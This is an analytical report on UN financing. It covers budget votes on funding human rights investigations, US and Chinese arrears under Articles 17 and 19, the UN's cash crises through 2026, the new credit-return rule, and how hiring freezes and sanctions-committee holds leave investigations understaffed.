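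Opponents reply that states should not have to pay for decisions they consider unlawful or partisan. Their most developed legal argument concerns the mechanism that collects evidence of crimes in Syria, which the Assembly created without Syria's consent. Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. Syria argued in 2022 that this made the mechanism illegal, and Russia called the founding resolution void. The same day, Ethiopia made a political case against the inquiry on Ethiopia, saying that African and other developing members of the Human Rights Council had voted against it and that the investigators had merely compiled media reports.

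Russia also argued that the UN's 193 members should not all have to pay for politically motivated resolutions. This argument deserves a better answer than it usually gets, because if the Fifth Committee must fund whatever the Council's 47 members order, the other 146 states have little say over costs they are legally bound to pay.

But the states making these arguments apply them inconsistently. In the 2020 negotiations, China and Russia tried to deny new money to the UN expert on human rights defenders, although the Council had agreed that mandate by consensus. According to Datt, every state behind the Russia-led lists except China was trying to defund scrutiny of itself. The Assembly has repeatedly voted to pay for the Syria mechanism despite the legal objection, and its own budget committee is an unlikely place to settle whether the Assembly exceeded its powers.

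Some states that defend funding for UN investigations are also inconsistent. At the December 2022 meeting, Israel forced a vote on the cost of asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion on its occupation of Palestinian territory. The Netherlands voted for the money, saying that the committee should fund whatever the Assembly approved. Hungary voted against, and Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Australia also abstained, although it said it supports resources for human rights even when it opposes the mandate. The money was approved by 105 votes to 13, with 37 abstentions.

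The United States also voted for all five Israeli attempts to defund investigations between 2018 and 2024, but opposed defunding other investigations. The European Union's rule is still better, because the alternative lets governments bargain over inquiries into their own conduct. But many states that defend the rule do so more readily when they like the mandate.

### What losing votes achieve

The sponsors of the Russia-led lists presumably know they will lose. For more than a decade, Cuba has proposed removing references to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to prevent mass atrocities. Its proposal lost again in 2025, by 77 votes to 23.

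As in the closed talks, an extreme demand can make a smaller cut look like a compromise. In December 2025, the states defending the investigations rejected the Russia-led list but accepted the Advisory Committee's cuts at the same meeting. Rejecting a proposal to remove all of an investigation's money does not restore any posts, so the public votes are a poor guide to whether an investigation has enough staff.

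Repeated votes also leave less room for negotiation. Several delegates told Datt that human rights language is essentially no longer negotiated, because everyone expects a vote. The committee held 13 votes on the regular budget in its 2024 main session, the most in any year that Datt examined. Many were on the Syria mechanism or Cuba's amendment, and not all concerned investigations.

A state that loses a vote can also put on record that it does not accept the expense. After the 2022 vote, Syria dissociated itself from the mechanism's funding and announced that it would meet its financial obligations for 2023 "accordingly", which seems to mean that it would deduct its share of the cost. Syria paid very little, so this hardly mattered. In December 2025, the United States dissociated itself from the funding of the commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territory and did not ask for a vote.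 The United States pays more than a fifth of the budget, so it has less need to win a vote.

As of 5 December 2026, the Fifth Committee had not voted on the 2027 budget. The most recent recorded vote on UN spending was in June, when the Assembly approved money for the peacekeeping force in Lebanon by 137 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to the United Nations. The United States and Israel were among the four votes against. Russia is likely to lead another attempt to remove money from a list of investigations in the last days of December, and past votes suggest it will lose by a wide margin.

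## Unpaid and late dues from the largest contributors

A government that loses a vote on an investigation still owes its share of the cost, but it can leave the bill unpaid, and the UN has no quick way to collect from a large contributor. On 30 September 2026, the United States owed the regular budget $1.31 billion, more than a third of what the Assembly had approved for the year. China has paid in full every year since 2022, but in one of those years it did so with only four days left.

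### The duty to pay

Under Article 17 of the Charter, members bear "the expenses of the Organization" in shares that the Assembly sets. The first serious dispute over that phrase was about paying for two military forces. The Assembly sent one to Egypt in 1956, after Israeli, British and French troops had invaded, and the Security Council authorised a larger one for the Congo in 1960. The Assembly charged members for both, and many did not pay. *United Nations Financing* (Magnusson, 1967), a study for the Library of Congress, puts the unpaid share for the Egypt force at roughly a third each year up to 1962. The Soviet Union maintained that the Assembly had voted the money "illegally", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *New Soviet Regime Refuses to Finance U.N. Forces in Gaza Area*.

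The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the costs of the two forces counted as expenses of the organisation. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court said they did, by nine votes to five. Its overview of the case defines such expenses as the amounts paid to carry out the UN's purposes. The Charter lists promoting human rights among those purposes, so the same test would very probably cover a human rights investigation. That weakens Syria and Russia's argument that a state need not pay for an inquiry it considers unlawful.

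The opinion was only advisory. In a separate opinion published with it (International Court of Justice, 1962), Judge Fitzmaurice complained that his colleagues had decided what counted as an expense without declaring what members were obliged to pay. The Soviet Union continued to refuse to pay.

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years' dues loses its vote in the Assembly, although the Assembly can let it keep the vote if it could not help falling behind. In late 1964 the Soviet Union owed $52.6 million for the two peacekeeping forces, and the United States demanded that the Assembly apply the penalty. If the Assembly refused, the United States threatened to make drastic cuts in its own contributions, then 37% of the UN's operating budget, according to Time's *United Nations Red Green or Yellow*. The Soviet Union replied that a penalty would force it to review its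 attitude to the UN.

Delegates went almost the whole session without voting on anything, to avoid a confrontation over the Soviet vote. The British representative later called it a "vast voteless wilderness". Albania broke the no-vote arrangement by bringing about a vote on 18 February 1965.

By the summer the United States had lost support for the penalty. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, Rusk reported that Canada would no longer back it and that Britain wanted to concede even more than the United States did. The record of the UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965) shows that on 1 September 1965 the Assembly agreed to resume normal work, not to raise Article 19 over the two forces, and to cover the shortfall with voluntary contributions.

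Rusk advised Johnson that, in return, the United States should no longer "feel bound to pay" for major UN activities to which it objected. In August 1965 Ambassador Arthur Goldberg told the UN that his government would not block the consensus, Time reported. According to a 1966 newspaper article in the archive Papers Past, the United States also reserved the right not to support future operations if it had compelling reasons.

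This reservation is narrower than current American practice. Rusk had peacekeeping forces in mind, and his memo also recommended sustaining "the integrity of the regular budget". One member's statement also cannot amend the Charter. But every large contributor could see from the episode that the Assembly would give up the penalty rather than risk losing a major power.

### How American arrears build up

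The most ordinary cause of American arrears is that the UN sends its bills in January, but the US fiscal year begins in October. The State Department has also deferred some payments by a year ever since President Reagan withheld dues in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024). Even without a political dispute, the UN waits until the last quarter of the year for much of the American money.

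American law adds to the debt. In 1994 Congress capped payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total, but the UN currently charges the United States 26.15%. Congress raised the cap between the 2001 and 2016 fiscal years and then let it fall back. By April 2024 the difference had produced more than $1.1 billion in arrears. Other laws restrict payments for UN activities related to the Palestinians.

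In the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress responded with the Helms-Biden agreement, which made payment of the arrears conditional on UN reforms. One result was that the American share of the regular budget fell from 25% to the present 22%, and the other members' shares rose to make up the difference. This was the second time the United States had gained a concession through financial pressure, after its threat to cut payments led to consensus budgeting in 1986.

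American withholding from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, achieved less. Two laws from the 1990s forbid American funding for any UN body that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state, or that grants full membership to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying, although it supported funding the UN. The United States withheld more than $600 million before it left the agency in 2018.

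UNESCO had lost its largest contributor over a membership vote unrelated to the quality of its work. Palestine remained a member throughout. Congress later allowed the president to waive the ban to counter Chinese influence or promote other national interests, and the United States rejoined in July 2023. The Trump administration announced another withdrawal two years later.

### The pause since 2025

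The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without paying the dues for the second half of 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. The Trump administration then paid nothing towards the regular budget for the rest of 2025. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), says the US paid the UN nothing at all in 2025. But the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) records a transfer of about $680 million for peacekeeping that October.

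Congress has been less consistent than the White House. In July 2025 it cancelled $201.8 million from the account that covers regular dues to the UN and other organisations, and $361.2 million for peacekeeping. In January 2026 both chambers agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House had tried to eliminate, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. But Congress usually approves lump sums and leaves the executive to decide which UN bodies get the money. A government can therefore fall behind on dues that its legislature has agreed to fund.

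The administration's stated reasons are mostly about the UN as a whole. Trump complains that the organisation does not live up to its potential. His 2026 budget request justified paying nothing for peacekeeping by citing "ongoing mission failures" and "disproportionately high" American dues. In April 2026 the administration reportedly circulated a document offering to pay a significant part of the debt if the Secretary-General changed the pension system and abolished more senior posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, has claimed credit for forcing the UN to accept real cuts, with some justification, since the Assembly did shrink the 2026 budget.

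Only a small part of the debt comes from withholding aimed at monitoring. The administration left the Human Rights Council in 2025, alleging bias against Israel, and has held back $10.6 million meant for it. That money is part of $153.4 million in what Washington calls "policy-based withholdings", according to *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report published by KSL. These withholdings are less than 4% of the more than $4 billion the UN said in May it was owed.

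Defenders of the American record also point to voluntary contributions. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Schaefer (2026) contrasted $11 billion in American voluntary contributions with China's $265 million in 2024, when China's dues across the UN system were $2.2 billion. This is a reasonable argument about generosity, but voluntary money does not help an investigation that depends on the regular budget. The United States has also cut its voluntary funding since then.

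### What the United States owes now

Published figures for the United States' debt to the UN in 2026 range from $1.31 billion to about $5 billion, depending mostly on the date and whether they include peacekeeping.

| Date in 2026 | Owed to the regular budget | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Nearly $2.2 billion | The 2026 bill, plus unpaid dues going back to late 2024 |
| 30 April, published in May | $2.04 billion | The United States paid $160 million in February |
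| 1 July, forecast for year end | $1.8 billion | The forecast assumed no new payments |
| 16 September | $1.312 billion | The United States paid $725 million on 15 September |
| 30 September | $1.31 billion | No further change |

The February and September payments account for the whole fall from $2.2 billion to $1.31 billion. The UN controller's forecast, reported in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), does not fit the other figures, because without new payments the debt should have stayed at $2.04 billion. Xinhua does not explain the difference, and the September payment has made the forecast obsolete. If the United States pays nothing more in 2026, it will end the year owing the regular budget about $1.31 billion.

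The higher totals include peacekeeping. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) confirms that Washington also paid $102 million for peacekeeping in September. But its peacekeeping debt rose from $2.25 billion at the end of April to $2.95 billion at the end of September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). New bills for the peacekeeping year that began in July probably explain most of the increase. After paying $827 million in September, Washington still owed about $4.3 billion in total, almost the same as in April. The American government says it owes much less than the UN claims.

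The UN's spring briefing, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), lists the largest debtors as of 30 April.

| Budget | Total unpaid | Largest debtors |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $2.8 billion | United States $2.04 billion, China $429 million, Japan $152 million |
| Peacekeeping | $3.5 billion | United States $2.25 billion, China $870 million, Venezuela $94 million |
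| Criminal tribunals | $91 million | United States $44 million, Russia $29 million, China $9 million |

The United States accounted for 73% of unpaid regular dues on that date. In February, UN officials had put its share of the arrears at 95%, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). Both percentages can be right if the February one covers only debts from earlier years, since the April total also includes bills that states such as China were still paying off during 2026. By October, unpaid regular dues had fallen to $1.46 billion, and India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that a single member owed more than 90% of the arrears.

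### Paying just enough to keep the vote

The UN applies Article 19 each January. It adds up what a member owes for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals, and the member loses its vote if the total equals or exceeds its combined dues for the two previous years. To keep the vote, the member has to pay at least enough to bring its debt below that amount.

The threshold for January 2027 is based on dues for 2025 and 2026. American regular dues were about $0.8 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in 2026. Sputnik's *聯合國秘書長辦公室：中國已繳納聯合國常規預算會費* (2026) reports that China's bill was just over $641 million for a 20% share, from which the 2026 American figure is calculated. The American share of peacekeeping costs was roughly 26% of $5.4 billion a year, or $2.8 billion over two years. The threshold is therefore about $4.3 billion.

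| | Two years' dues | Owed before the September payments | Owed after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $1.5 billion | $2.04 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Peacekeeping | $2.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Total | $4.3 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.2 billion |

The table excludes the tribunals, which add only about $44 million to the debt. The peacekeeping debt after the payments is $2.38 billion for current missions plus $528 million for closed ones; both figures are from Karymova (2026), in *Дюжаррик*.

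Without the September payments, the United States would have been about $0.7–0.8 billion over the limit. With them it is very close to the limit, and this estimate is too rough to show whether it is over or under. The UN has the exact figures, and its spokesman Farhan Haq said on 16 September that the United States was no longer at risk under Article 19 in 2027, according to RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026). In August, former UN official Eugene Chen had expected that the United States would have to pay more than the planned $725 million.

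The State Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its reasons for the $725 million payment. The amount is consistent with Washington having worked out the minimum and paid it, but it is also close to one year's regular dues, so the department may simply have paid one bill.

Article 19 limits how much a state can owe without losing its vote, but does not force it to repay the debt. Suppose a state owes $100 million a year. It can pay nothing until its arrears are just under $200 million, then pay $100 million every year and keep its vote indefinitely without ever repaying the arrears. For the United States, the equivalent debt is more than a full year of the UN's regular budget.

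A state can also choose which UN budget to pay into, because all its dues count towards the total that determines whether it keeps its vote. The United States put most of the money it paid in September into the regular budget, which helps the human rights office, but paying the same amount towards peacekeeping would have protected its vote equally well.

By pressing for UN cuts, the United States is reducing the amount it can owe without losing its vote, because a smaller budget lowers that limit. In January 2028 the larger dues of 2025 will drop out of the calculation, so a debt that is safe now may then be too high.

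Because the threshold depends on a member's dues, small states can lose their votes over small debts. In January 2026 Venezuela owed the regular budget $38 million and had lost its vote, while the United States owed nearly 60 times as much and could still vote. The penalty is also fairly mild for a permanent member of the Security Council, which would keep its veto. But the United States faced losing its Assembly vote shortly before both the Helms-Biden agreement and the payments of September 2026, so the threat probably has some influence in Washington.

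### China's late payments

China's payment dates moved steadily later until 2024 and have since moved earlier.

| Year | China's share | Paid in full | Time left in the budget year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.25% | Late September | About three months |
| 2023 | 15.25% | Mid-November | About six weeks |
| 2024 | 15.25% | 27 December | Four days |
| 2025 | 20% | 29 October | About nine weeks |
| 2026 | 20% | By 2 September | About four months |

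*UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (Mishra, 2025) gives the 2025 date. Eastmoney's *中国全额缴纳2026年联合国会费* (2026) reports the UN spokesman's announcement that China had become the 133rd member to pay in full for 2026. China had paid about a third of its bill by the end of April, so it does not always leave the whole sum until the end.

China's late payments do not endanger its vote. Article 19 penalizes a state only when its arrears reach two years of dues, and a state that pays eleven months late every year never owes that much.

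China has not publicly explained the delays. *中方敦促美国缴纳联合国会费摊款* (许, 2026) reports that China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, told the Fifth Committee on 30 June 2026 that the largest contributor's long-standing arrears were the root cause of the cash crisis. He was right about the scale of the American debt, but China had not fully paid its own bill by that day. The Secretary-General has attributed the UN's cash shortages mainly to the United States, but at times to China as well.

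No public evidence establishes why China pays late. Some of the delay might be deliberate pressure on the UN, since China also argues for cuts to human rights funding, but the payment dates give little support to this explanation. China paid two months earlier in 2025 than in 2024, yet it still pressed for cuts late that year, and it paid even earlier in 2026. Late dues also hold up the development work that China wants the UN to protect. An internal budget schedule or a wish to hold on to the cash could explain the same pattern.

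### Predictable and unpredictable delays

The approved budget for 2026 averages about $290 million a month. China's dues cover a little over two months of the budget, and American dues cover about two and a half. If China always paid on 1 October, the Secretariat could plan its spending around that date, but it would need enough cash to last until then. That would still be a burden, because the UN would be lending China more than $600 million interest-free for most of the year.

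Late dues are harder to manage when the payment date changes from year to year. In the autumn of 2024 the Secretariat was waiting for about $550 million from China, which had paid in September in 2022 and in November in 2023. The payment did not arrive until 27 December. Officials could have committed the money in September, before they had it, or waited and had four days left in the year to spend it.

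Uncertainty about dues is a particular problem for investigations, because they need staff for months at a time. An office that hires an investigator in March has to be confident that it can pay the salary in November. Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told the Fifth Committee in May 2026 that her department could commit more money to programmes if it were more confident about collections. She asked members to tell the UN when they planned to pay.

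The American pause has been worse than a shifting payment date, because in January 2026 the United States had not told the UN whether it would pay at all. The Secretariat expected to collect 91.1% of the year's dues, but in May it had only enough cash to meet its obligations until mid-August, so it kept its spending restrictions. The United States paid the $725 million in mid-September. If it had promised in January to pay that sum on the same date, the UN would still have been short of cash in the summer, but it could have released some money earlier.

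### Refusing to pay for one programme

Governments sometimes deduct the cost of a programme they dislike from their dues. This has very little effect on the programme itself, because regular dues go into one pool and the Assembly decides how to spend it.

The commission of inquiry on the Congo, for example, has a budget of about $3.9 million, and the American share, at 22%, is roughly $860,000. If the United States withheld this amount, the UN would be short by 0.025% of the regular budget, but the commission would still have permission to spend $3.9 million. If the Secretariat spread the shortage evenly, the commission would lose about $1,000 and other programmes would lose the rest. The United States would still owe the $860,000, which would count towards its arrears under Article 19.

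The United States would have to withhold all of its regular dues to take the full $860,000 from the commission this way. The Secretary-General could in theory cut the commission's budget by the full amount of a small deduction, but that would let one member overrule the Assembly's decision to fund it.

The $10.6 million that Washington has withheld over the Human Rights Council is therefore better understood as a protest than as a cut to the Council's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress generally imposes such restrictions to express disapproval or encourage reform. The much larger sums that the United States has failed to pay for reasons not specific to the Council have done more harm to human rights investigations.

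A targeted refusal is much more effective against voluntary funding, because a programme loses the whole amount when a donor withdraws an earmarked grant. It also works against an organisation that collects its own dues. When the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the agency could not spread the loss across the rest of the UN and had to manage without its largest contributor's dues.

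## How unpaid dues become a cash crisis

When states don't pay their dues, the UN can run short of cash even though its approved budget stays the same, because the budget only authorizes spending. By 1 July 2026, the UN had collected 56% of the year's dues, according to PassBlue's *‘We’ve Prevented a Crash,’ Says UN Controller About the Organization’s Cash Woes* (2026).

The full budget comes to about $290 million a month, about 70% of which goes to salaries. Massoud explains in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that the UN may not borrow from banks. When cash runs short, officials therefore slow other spending and use reserves to meet payroll.

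The UN is somewhat short of cash even in a good year, because most members pay late. Only 55 of the 193 members paid their 2026 dues within the 30-day deadline, according to PassBlue's *The UN Chief’s Plan to Ease the Organization’s Cash Crunch* (2026). Nine members, including the United States, Argentina and Pakistan, have not paid in full by the end of any year since 2019, according to ISHR's *UN liquidity crisis* (2026).

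Officials have to forecast when the money will come, and they are often wrong. In 2025, collections were $160 million below the forecast at the end of June and $185 million above it at the end of September, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). To be safe, the Secretariat sets a "cash conservation" target, the part of the approved budget it will try not to spend. It started 2025 with a target of $400 million and, without needing a vote by member states, raised this in March to about $600 million, roughly a sixth of the budget.

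### The reserves

The Assembly set up the Working Capital Fund in 1946 to cover spending until dues arrive. Members advanced $150 million of it. In 2022 the Assembly added $100 million left unspent from the 2021 budget, and the fund has stood at $250 million since 2023.

When that fund is empty, the Secretariat turns to a second reserve, the Special Account, and then borrows from the accounts of operations that have ended. It used to borrow from closed peacekeeping missions, but in 2022 the UN General Assembly decided to return those missions' surplus cash to members and let the Secretariat use surplus cash from closed international tribunals instead. The Assembly described the tribunals' money as a "last resort".

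| Reserve | Amount | Months of spending at the 2026 budget level |
|---|---|---|
| Working Capital Fund | $250 million | 0.9 |
| Special Account, September 2025 | $238 million | 0.8 |
| Closed tribunals, amount borrowed in November 2024 | $130 million | 0.5 |
| Total | $618 million | 2.1 |

Even when full, these reserves hold less than China's yearly dues and much less than the $767 million that the United States owes for 2026 alone. They can cover the gap if one of the UN's two largest payers is about two months late, but not if it doesn't pay at all.

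The Secretariat also has to refill the reserves from dues. It can use a late payment to repay what it borrowed, but if the member doesn't pay, the reserve stays empty and cannot help the following year. Slides that the United Nations (2025) showed delegates list the Working Capital Fund as empty at the end of September 2024, December 2024 and September 2025.

### How the old credit rule spread one year's shortage to the next

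If the UN spends less in a budget year than the Assembly approved, its members are entitled to the difference as credits, which the UN deducts from their later dues. This is reasonable if everyone has paid, because the UN then has the unspent money. Until June 2026, however, the UN also had to give credits for money it had never received.

Suppose the budget is 100 and a member with a 22% share pays nothing. The UN collects 78 and spends all of it. On paper it has underspent by 22, so it credits 22 to the members according to their shares. The member that paid nothing is entitled to almost 5 of this.

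The Assembly then approves another budget of 100. After deducting the credits, the UN can bill its members for only 78. Even if they all pay, including the member that didn't pay before, the UN can again spend only 78. The remaining 22 counts as unspent and is credited to members again. One missed payment therefore reduces what the UN can spend every year until the member pays its old debt.

If the member never pays, the shortage grows. The UN bills 78 in the second year and collects 61, then bills 61 in the third year and collects 47. The UN's Board of Auditors called this a "potentially dangerous spiral", according to Camelli's *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works*.

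The real process is slower, partly because credits take an extra year to reach members. Money the UN didn't spend in 2024, for example, came off the bills for 2026. Members also pay some of their old debts. But the credits still grew from $114 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2026, and they would have reached $420 million in 2027 under the old rule. The Secretary-General overestimated this growth when he warned in October 2025 that credits could reach $600 million in 2027, as Mishra reported.

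### Whether paying late amounts to paying less

Datt argues that China benefits from this rule. If China pays too late for the UN to spend the money, China gets a credit for the unspent amount, so it is "essentially, like the US, not paying in full".

Suppose, in the same example, that a second member with a 20% share pays in the last week of December and the 22% payer still hasn't paid. Leaving reserves aside, the UN can spend only 58 during the year. It ends the year with 20 in the bank and owes its members 42 in credits.

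The late payer's share of those credits is 8.4. It would have received 4.4 of this even if it had paid in January, because of the other member's absence. Its own lateness therefore earns it 4, which is a fifth of its payment. The other 16 goes to the rest of the members:

| Member | Share of the budget | Paid | Credit caused by the late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent member | 22% | 0 | 4.4 |
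| Late payer | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |
| All others, who paid on time | 58% | 58 | 11.6 |

The absent member gains more from the late payment than the late payer does. Each state's discount is proportional to its share, whether it paid in January or December.

The actual sums also show that Datt's claim is too strong as a description of what China pays. The UN left $255 million of its 2024 budget unspent, and China, whose share that year was 15.25%, was entitled to about $39 million of this. That autumn, months after the 30-day deadline, China still owed about $550 million. Even if its lateness caused all of the underspending, it recovered about 7% of what it owed.

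It is more convincing as a description of what the UN loses. In the example, the UN could not do approved work worth 20, even though the late-paying member had paid in full by 31 December. One of Datt's interviewees pointed out that if late payments make the Secretariat freeze hiring, it cannot hire those people retroactively once the money arrives. Late payment therefore works like a budget cut, with a small refund to every member.

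### The crises from 2018 to 2025

The UN had $412 million in cash at the end of 2010 and was $306 million short at the end of 2019, according to the International Peace Institute's *Resolving the UN's Financial Crisis* (2020). In 2018, for the first time in recent years, it had to pay salaries with money from closed peacekeeping missions.

The UN used up its reserves in 2019. The Secretariat began drawing on the Working Capital Fund in July and had emptied it by August. The Special Account ran out in late September, and the Secretariat then borrowed from closed missions again to make payroll. The shortage reached $520 million in November, the largest from 2018 to 2022, according to figures that the United Nations (2023) gave the Fifth Committee. The UN was borrowing in 15 of the 24 months of 2018 and 2019.

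The next three years were easier. The deficit still reached $334 million in December 2020, but in 2021 and 2022 the Working Capital Fund was enough to cover the shortfall. In 2022, when China paid in September, the Secretariat did not need to hold back any spending, though it still borrowed the whole fund towards the end of the year.

By the end of 2023, members owed $859 million, then a record, and the UN had only $67 million left in its reserves. It also had to return $114 million in credits. Officials calculated in January 2024 that spending the full budget would cause a default by August, so they set out to save $350 million.

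Even with these savings, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from the Working Capital Fund for the September payroll, $226.9 million from the Special Account in October, and $130 million from the closed tribunals for November. The UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, later told delegates that the Secretariat "almost ran out of cash" in December. Large payments in the last days of the year let the Secretariat repay the tribunals and the Special Account, but not the Working Capital Fund.

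Late payments caused much of the UN's cash shortage in 2024, and payments that arrived in December eased it somewhat. Members still owed $760 million at the end of the year, and the UN began 2025 with a deficit of $135 million.

The 2025 crisis was different because the United States paid nothing towards the regular budget all year. By the end of September the UN had again borrowed the whole Working Capital Fund. It collected 76.7% of the year's dues, close to the 78% in the example, and ended 2025 owed a record $1.57 billion. China had paid in full by October, but that did not make up for the missing US dues.

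In October 2025 the Secretary-General asked the Assembly to suspend the return of $298.9 million in credits, so that he could use the money if collections in 2026 fell short. He did not get the suspension. According to confidential documents seen by PassBlue, credits worth 9.3% of the regular budget went back to members in 2026.

### The warning of January 2026

In a letter to members at the end of January 2026, the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said the UN could run out of cash by July. He wrote that the situation was "categorically different" from earlier shortages because some decisions not to pay had been formally announced. According to Massoud, a UN official told reporters that the organisation might have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September meeting of world leaders.

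The Secretary-General's distinction between late payment and non-payment is valid, although he had an incentive to sound alarmed because he was also asking members to change the credit rule. The UN can prepare for late dues by slowing its spending and borrowing from reserves. If the dues never arrive, it cannot repay the reserves or resume the work it postponed.

### The new credit rule

On 30 June 2026 the Fifth Committee and then the full Assembly agreed by consensus to change the credit rule. The UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026) applies the change to the regular budget, peacekeeping and the international tribunals.

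The UN still calculates each member's credit the same way, but it now divides the credits into two parts. It returns the first part automatically. This part consists of money set aside for commitments it later cancelled, income above the budgeted amount, and dues it received but did not spend. If a member is in arrears, the UN deducts this part from the debt.

The second part is the underspending caused by unpaid dues. The UN records this as a debt to its members and returns it only when the missing dues are paid. The UN treats states separately if outside financial obstacles prevent them from paying. Russia's delegate took these obstacles to include sanctions that block bank transfers.

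In the example with one absent member, the change has the following effect on what the UN can spend from a budget of 100:

| Situation | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: the 22% payer is absent | 78 | 78 |
| Year 2: it pays its new bill but not its old debt | 78 | 100 |
| Year 2: it is still absent | 61 | 78 |
| Year 3: it is still absent | 47 | 78 |

The new rule stops the shortage from growing but does not fill the original gap. It is also fair to the members that paid, although they have to wait for some of their credits. The UN spent all 78 they paid on work they had approved, so it had none of their money left to return.

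The new rule does little about late payment. If a member that owes 20% of the budget pays in the last week of December, the UN has the cash but must still return it to all the members through smaller bills the next year. The next year's budget does not suffer, because the UN can use the late payment to make up for the smaller bills. But it cannot spend that money on top of the new budget to catch up on the work it missed.

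The rule is a four-year trial. It first applied to the peacekeeping bills of July 2026 and will first affect the regular budget in January 2027. Xinhua gives a start date of 1 July 2027, but this conflicts with the resolution's text. The Assembly is due to decide at its 83rd session, which starts in September 2028, whether to keep the rule.

Under the old rule, the UN would have returned about $225 million for peacekeeping in July 2026, $420 million for the regular budget in January 2027 and $900 million for peacekeeping in July 2027. Together these make up the $1.5 billion that Ramanathan told the Fifth Committee he had expected to return. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* reports that he now expects to return about $320 million over the same period. Some of the $420 million may therefore still go back to members, if the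 UN has the cash.

The savings are large, but the reform brings in no new dues, and Ramanathan said the only real fix was for all members to pay in full. "We've ensured that the boat can get to the coast," he told journalists the next day, adding that this did not make it strong enough to keep sailing. Eugene Chen, the former UN official, told PassBlue that appeals for full payment were not enough. He thought the UN had to accept that the United States now chooses which parts of the organisation to pay for, and find a way to keep working without rewarding it for doing so.

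### What happened after August

The day after the vote, Ramanathan said the UN still had no cash for the regular budget beyond the end of August. He promised to hold the September meeting of world leaders anyway by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). China still owed $428 million for the year, which he expected it to pay in two parts, one in September and one by the end of December.

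China paid sooner than that, settling its whole bill by 2 September. The United States then paid $725 million on 15 September. Together, the two payments totaled about $1.15 billion, enough to cover the full budget for four months, or roughly the rest of the year. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reported that the leaders' meeting went ahead in late September under strict cash-saving measures.

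The UN therefore got through September because its two largest payers sent money, not because of the new credit rule, which had not yet affected the regular budget. In the January letter, the shortage was predicted for July. The predicted date moved to mid-August in the May forecast and to the end of August in the July forecast. These changes do not show that the warnings were false, because each forecast depended on how much members would pay in the meantime. China completed its payment within days of the last predicted date.

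At the end of September, members owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier but still almost twice what they owed at the end of 2024. When the Secretary-General presented his 2027 budget in October, he warned that efficiency savings would not be enough to end the cash crisis, according to Global Issues.

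## Hiring freezes, abolished posts and what monitors stop doing

In April 2024 the Human Rights Council postponed or cancelled 17 activities it had ordered, including a written update on Myanmar, because the human rights office could not pay for them, according to Datt. A cash shortage affects an investigation mostly by leaving it short of staff. There are other ways to leave an investigation short of staff, and some of them don't require a cash crisis.

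### Four kinds of understaffing

| | What happened | What the budget shows | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post never approved | The Assembly refused the request, usually on the Advisory Committee's advice | No post | A new request and a new agreement |
| Post frozen | The Assembly approved the post, but the Secretariat lacks the cash to fill it | A vacant post | Cash, then months of recruitment |
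| Post abolished | The Assembly removed a post it had approved earlier | No post | A new request and a new agreement |
| Appointment blocked | A member of a Security Council sanctions committee objects to an expert | A funded place | That member's consent, or another candidate |

A hiring freeze leaves posts in place, but it hurts new investigations more than old ones, even if no state asks for that. An office that stops hiring keeps its current staff, so an inquiry that began five years ago keeps most of its team while one that began last month has nobody. ISHR describes this pattern at the human rights office, where most of the vacancies in late 2025 related to recent Council resolutions.

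A hiring freeze can also lead the Assembly to abolish posts. According to ISHR, nearly all the posts that the office lost in the 2026 budget were vacant because of the freeze. Suppose an office has 100 posts and a freeze keeps 29 of them empty. If the Assembly abolishes 18 of the empty posts, the office has 82 left, 11 of them empty. Its vacancy rate falls from 29% to 13%, although the same 71 people work there. If the missing dues then arrive, the office can hire 11 people instead of 29, and it has to request the other 18 posts again.

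### How one member can keep an expert out

The Security Council supervises its sanctions through committees, each with the same 15 members as the Council. Many committees rely on a panel of independent experts who trace weapons, money and travel that break the sanctions. After the Council votes to create or renew a panel, the Secretariat proposes experts, and the Secretary-General appoints them if no committee member objects.

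The committees decide by consensus, so any member can reject a candidate, or place a hold while it considers the matter, and the other 14 cannot outvote it. Even the ten elected members have this power, although they have no veto in the Council itself. A hold is also harder to see than a veto because the committees handle appointments in private.

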